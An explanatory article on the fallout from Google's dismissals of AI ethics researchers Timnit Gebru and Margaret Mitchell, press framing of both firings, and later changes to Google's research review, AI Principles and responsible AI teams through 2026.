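A week later the Ethical AI team asked Google to remove Kacholia from its management chain, alleging that she had shut Bengio out of the decision to fire Gebru, according to Dastin and Dave's *Google staff demand exec step aside after ethicist's firing* (2020). The same day, nine Democrats in Congress wrote to Pichai about Google's plans to review the firing and its policies for publishing research. Representative Yvette Clarke and Senator Ron Wyden led the letter, and the signers included Senators Elizabeth Warren and Cory Booker. The lawmakers raised concerns about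 bias in large language models, corporate influence over AI research, and Google's lack of diversity. This summary comes from MIT Technology Review, as quoted in the newsletter alphabetworkers under the title *Continued repercussions from Google's firing of Dr. Timnit Gebru*.

### Who obtained the documents

Platformer obtained both Gebru's email to the list and Dean's email to staff, and NPR and CJR credited it. When VentureBeat requested comment for *Google AI ethics co-lead Timnit Gebru says she was fired*, a Google spokesperson replied with a link to Platformer. The Hill's *Google CEO says company will review disputed dismissal of top AI researcher* reports that Dean later posted his email publicly.

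Bender gave MIT Technology Review the draft paper but asked it not to publish the text because the authors did not want such an early version circulating. VentureBeat also had a copy and seems to have reported on it slightly earlier. Both quoted a sentence that described relying on datasets too large to document as "inherently risky", wording that the authors dropped before publication.

### Email, paper or both

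A Google News listing of headlines about the exit includes reporters' names but not their outlets. One headline is by Megan Rose Dickey. She was at TechCrunch in 2018 and still appears there in a later news listing, so the headline is very probably TechCrunch's. The other outlets in this table also come from matching reporters' names.

| Outlet | Headline | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| TechCrunch (inferred) | Google's Ethical AI co-lead "says she was fired for sending an email" | Her email |
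| The New York Times | "Google Researcher Says She Was Fired Over Paper Highlighting Bias in A.I." | The paper |
| The Verge | "Google fires prominent AI ethicist Timnit Gebru" | None |
| The Wall Street Journal | "Prominent AI Researcher Says Google Fired Her After Dispute Over Her Work, Impolitic Email" | Both |

Only The Verge stated the firing as fact. The other three attributed the claim to Gebru, which was safer while Google insisted she had resigned.

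The headlines differed more on the cause. The one on Dickey's article suggested a dispute about workplace conduct, in which an employee sent an email and lost her job, and did not mention a research paper. The New York Times presented it as a dispute over research freedom but left out the email that Kacholia had cited, and bias was only one of the research paper's subjects. The Wall Street Journal covered both causes and came closest to the sequence of events, although "impolitic" is a judgment on Gebru's email.

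Gebru, not Google, was the first to publicly give the explanation in the email headline. She tweeted on 2 December that Dean had fired her "for my email to Brain women and Allies". Reporters had little else to go on at first, and Bloomberg's *Google's Co-Head of Ethical AI Says She Was Fired for Email* (2020) relied on her tweets when the email's contents were still unknown. Dean, however, told staff that she left because of the conditions she had set.

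Editors could also change a story's emphasis through the headline alone. The Star's *Google's co-head of ethical AI says she was fired for email* (2020) and the Los Angeles Times article are based on the same interview with Gebru and open with almost the same text. In The Star's headline she lost her job for an email, while in the Los Angeles Times headline she lost it for challenging Google on diversity.

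## Mitchell's firing and what became of Google's ethics work

Mitchell led the Ethical AI team alone after Gebru left, and she openly criticized Google's decision. In an email quoted by VentureBeat, she told the company that firing Gebru would be "forever after a really, really, really terrible decision". She wrote in a public letter that racism and sexism seemed to have fueled the firing, according to ZDNet's *Google fires top ethical AI expert Margaret Mitchell*.

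A source told Axios that in January 2021 Mitchell had used automated scripts to search her own corporate messages for examples of discrimination against Gebru (Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry*, 2021).

Google locked Mitchell out of its network around 19 January. According to Kahn's *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher* (2021), the company said its systems had done so automatically after detecting that someone had taken thousands of files and sent them to several outside accounts. In a longer version of the statement, which The Next Web printed, Google explained that an account locks if someone may have compromised its login or if it breaks an automated rule on sensitive data. Software may have started the lockout, but managers decided how long it lasted, and they kept her out until 19 February, a month that most news reports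 rounded up to five weeks.

Mitchell belonged to the Alphabet Workers Union, which about 200 workers at Google and its parent company had formed in January. The union said it was "concerned" that Google was retaliating against her for her activism and her support of Gebru, according to Kahn's *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (2021).

### Marian Croak's appointment

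On 18 February Google put ten research teams, including Ethical AI, under Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering and one of its most senior Black executives. She was best known for her work on internet telephony. Bloomberg had reported the change the evening before, and several members of Ethical AI said they learned of it from the press.

*Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) reported that Megan Kacholia, the vice president who had dismissed Gebru, would no longer oversee these researchers. The team had asked for this in December. But Croak would report to Jeff Dean, who had defended Gebru's dismissal, so the team remained under his control.

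Axios pointed out that none of Croak's work related directly to ethical AI. Croak mentioned her dissertation on the social causes of bias between groups in *Marian Croak's vision for responsible AI at Google*, an interview by Hejazi Moghadam (2021). She said the field had a lot of conflict over whose definition of fairness or safety to use, and she wanted people to discuss it "in a more diplomatic way". Researchers do disagree about those definitions, but the Ethical AI team's quarrel was with its own management. Gebru, who had once confided in Croak, told VentureBeat that it was "incredibly hurtful to see her legitimizing" what Dean and his subordinates had done.

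### The firing on 19 February

The next day, a Friday, Google told employees that it had finished its inquiry into Gebru's exit, but it did not release the findings. Dean wrote in a memo that the company "could have and should have handled this situation with more sensitivity", and he apologized. A few hours later Mitchell tweeted, "I'm fired."

Google confirmed Mitchell's firing in a statement to Axios, saying that a review of "this manager's conduct" had found multiple violations of its code of conduct and security policies (Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader*). The violations included the removal of "confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees". Google did not identify the documents or the people who received them.

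Mitchell told VentureBeat she was "confused and hurting" and declined to comment further. On Twitter she wrote that she had tried to "raise concerns about race & gender inequity" and to speak up about Gebru's firing. Shortly before announcing her dismissal, she had tweeted that Google was increasingly punishing her team for the trauma that firing Gebru had caused.

These accounts are easier to reconcile than Google's and Gebru's were in December. Google described what Mitchell did with the files, and she explained why she did it. She does not seem to have denied moving them. Most companies would treat sending thousands of files to outside accounts as a serious breach, and colleagues whose private data she took had a fair complaint. But an employee who suspects discrimination has an obvious reason to keep copies of the evidence, and any useful evidence would include other people's messages.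 The charge of retaliation depends on whether Google would have fired an employee for the same conduct if they had no quarrel with management, and Google has published nothing that would settle that question.

### The headlines on Mitchell

A news listing gives TechCrunch's headline as "Google fires top AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell" and names Megan Rose Dickey as the reporter. The headline on Dickey's December article had attributed the claim of a firing to Gebru, but this one stated the firing as fact. That was reasonable, because Google had insisted that Gebru resigned but agreed that it had dismissed Mitchell. Reuters reported in its opening sentence that Google had fired Mitchell, "they both said" (The Business Standard's *Google fires second AI ethics leader as dispute over research, diversity grows*).

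Wired was more cautious. Its headline attributed the news to Mitchell, as the second AI researcher to say that Google had fired her. Mitchell announced the firing herself, and Wired may have published before Google confirmed it, so the attribution need not mean that Wired doubted her. Axios stated the firing as fact in its headline but attributed it to Mitchell in its first sentence.

Wired connected the firing with Gebru's case by calling Mitchell the "second" researcher. Axios and Fortune did the same with the word "another", and Bloomberg's headline presented the firing as an escalation of a continuing saga. TechCrunch's headline made no such connection and gave no cause. It was the most neutral of these, but anyone who had missed the December news would have thought the firing was an isolated case.

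Sky News used the most charged wording. Its headline, reproduced in Coast FM's *Google sacks founder of its artificial intelligence ethics programme* (2021), put the firing "amid 'sexism and discrimination' claims". The quoted words come from a tweet Mitchell posted in early February, before she lost her job. According to The Vibes, she wrote that she was concerned about Gebru's firing "and its relationship to sexism and discrimination". Readers of the headline could easily have thought she was talking about her own dismissal, or even that someone had accused her of sexism. Sky gave Google's reason in the opening sentence but not in the headline.

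Much of the reporting behind these stories came from Axios, which first reported the end of the inquiry, and Bloomberg, which first reported Croak's appointment.

### What Google changed

After the inquiry, Google promised to tie the pay of vice presidents and above partly to diversity goals, simplify its process for publishing research, hire more staff to work on retention, and adopt new procedures for sensitive employee exits.

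Publication review mattered most to researchers. Google had added an extra review for papers on "sensitive topics", which three employees told Reuters began in June 2020 (Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'*, 2020). The topics included China, the oil industry, Covid-19, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services.

Dean admitted at a staff meeting on the day of Mitchell's firing that Google's process for reviewing research "is and was confusing" and said he had asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules. Reuters heard a recording of the meeting, and BusinessLIVE published its report as *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021). Another executive said that teams were testing a questionnaire to assess each project's risks and that most papers would need no extra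 vetting. Ghahramani said of research critical of Google itself, "We need to be comfortable with that discomfort."

Earlier that month Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, had emailed hundreds of colleagues about company lawyers' changes to a paper he co-wrote on extracting training data from large language models. According to Carlini, the lawyers required the researchers to change "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and to delete references to Google technology and the finding that AI had leaked copyrighted content. Google replied that it had no issue with the paper's subject but that some legal terms were inaccurate. This might explain the removal of "breach", but not the change to "concerns", which is not a legal term.

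At the end of the year, Google said in its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) that it had made research review more consistent and transparent, appointed human resources specialists to review certain sensitive exits, and more than doubled its retention team. It described these changes as a response to the departure of "a prominent researcher", without naming Gebru.

Alex Hanna, who worked on the Ethical AI team until February 2022, did not think the review had improved. She called the approval process "really arduous" and said a paper's reception depended heavily on who reviewed it, according to Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team, Google is light on details*. Google declined to tell Tech Brew whether it had changed the process, although it had already claimed in its own update that it had.

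The update also describes a decision on large language models, the subject of Gebru's disputed paper. In 2021, Google's council of senior executives let research on them continue "cautiously", but ruled that Google should not launch one without a full review under the AI Principles. Google Cloud also continued a pause, begun in 2020, on building custom AI to judge people's creditworthiness, because of the risk of bias. By Google's own account, then, its internal reviews could still restrain its products after it had dismissed both leaders of the Ethical AI team.

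### The promise to double the ethics staff

In May 2021 Croak announced at a Wall Street Journal event that Google would double its AI ethics research staff to 200 in the coming years and increase the group's budget. She gave no timeline or budget figure. Meredith Whittaker, who had already left Google, said the company was promising to double a group that it had "just very publicly decimated" (Tech Brew's *What on earth are they doing?*). Dylan Baker, an engineer on the Ethical AI team, called extra staff "nothing but posturing" as long as executives would block or fire people they found threatening.

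Google made the promise while its reputation among researchers was suffering. Staff had resigned, job candidates had turned down interviews, and a leading AI ethics conference had suspended Google's sponsorship. In the same week as Croak's announcement, Black in AI, Queer in AI and Widening NLP, three groups that work for wider representation in the field, said they would stop taking sponsorship from Google.

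By June 2022 Google still would not say how many people it had added. Hanna told Tech Brew that the promised doubling "definitely hasn't happened", while Croak said only that her teams were "continuing to grow". Hanna and Baker had both left to work with Gebru, so they were hardly neutral, and a year was early to judge a promise about the "coming years", but Google could have answered them by releasing the figure.

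Accounts differ on the size of the merger. VentureBeat reported that Croak had taken over ten teams, while Tulsee Doshi, the new organization's head of product, said it began as five or six. Google wrote in its update that it had combined "dozens" of teams into a group that was "growing to 200 experts". Google could have approached 200 by transferring existing employees as well as by hiring.

Doshi thought the merger had helped by giving the researchers more visibility with senior management and making it easier to turn work such as model cards into tools for the whole company. Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Croak's division, also believed Google was "heading in the right direction". But he said that product teams did not have to get ethics reviews from his group, which had to persuade them that ethics would improve their products. If the group failed to persuade them, "it's not like they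 stop making the product". YouTube and Safe Search did ask for reviews, but he considered them exceptions. Baker said more staff or money would not change who held the power, because "if they wanted to fire everybody tomorrow, they could".

### Gebru and Mitchell after Google

Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in December 2021, a year after she left Google. DAIR described itself as an independent, community-rooted institute that would counter big technology companies' influence on AI. Hanna and Baker joined in 2022. The headline of Devin Coldewey's TechCrunch article on the launch began "After being pushed out of Google", which contradicts Google's claim that Gebru had simply resigned.

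Later in 2021, Mitchell joined Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Unlike Gebru, she went back to working on ethics inside a company.

### Google's new AI Principles

In February 2025 Google removed its list of AI applications that it had promised not to pursue, as The Boston Globe's *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* reported. James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, explained why in a post, *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a technology that billions of people use, and that governments and standards bodies now had their own frameworks. They also cited global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together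 on AI that "supports national security".

Two of the four original limits remain in a looser form. Google still promises to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It also says it will assess whether benefits substantially outweigh risks. In 2018, that test was the exception to its ban on harmful technology. Google removed the explicit bans on weapons and on surveillance that violates international norms, and Manyika and Hassabis did not mention the removal. When Agence France-Presse asked about the change, Google referred the agency to their post, according to Fortune (2025).

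The national security argument is at least a reason to drop the ban on weapons, but it is a poor reason to drop the limit on surveillance, because that limit already allowed Google to do any surveillance work that respected international norms.

Google dropped its "aspirational hiring goals" for underrepresented groups the same week, HR Grapevine's *Google ends diversity hiring targets in latest DEI U-turn* (2025) reported. Under the 2021 reforms, executives' progress on diversity was supposed to affect their pay, and without hiring goals there is less to measure that progress against.

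### Where the responsible AI teams are now

Google has since broken up or moved most of the groups that did this work. In early 2024 the responsible innovation team, which handled day-to-day reviews under the AI Principles, lost its founder and leader, Jen Gennai. Google transferred 90% of the team to trust and safety, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details (OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*).

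That April, Pichai moved the responsible AI teams in Google's research division, where Croak's organization had been, to Google DeepMind. He wrote in *Building for our AI future* that he wanted them "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled".

In August 2026 Google decided to move an AI responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. Some employees feared that the team would lose independence and be less able to spot risks in new models, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). The team assesses the risks of Google's Gemini models, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats, as Darth Sahara reported in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026).

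There is a case for separating reviewers from the lab whose models they review. But global affairs has its own interest in how Google looks to governments, and the move distances reviewers from the models, which Pichai had wanted them close to in 2024. Dean, who had overseen the Ethical AI team through both firings, left in a wider shake-up the same month (SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves*, 2026).
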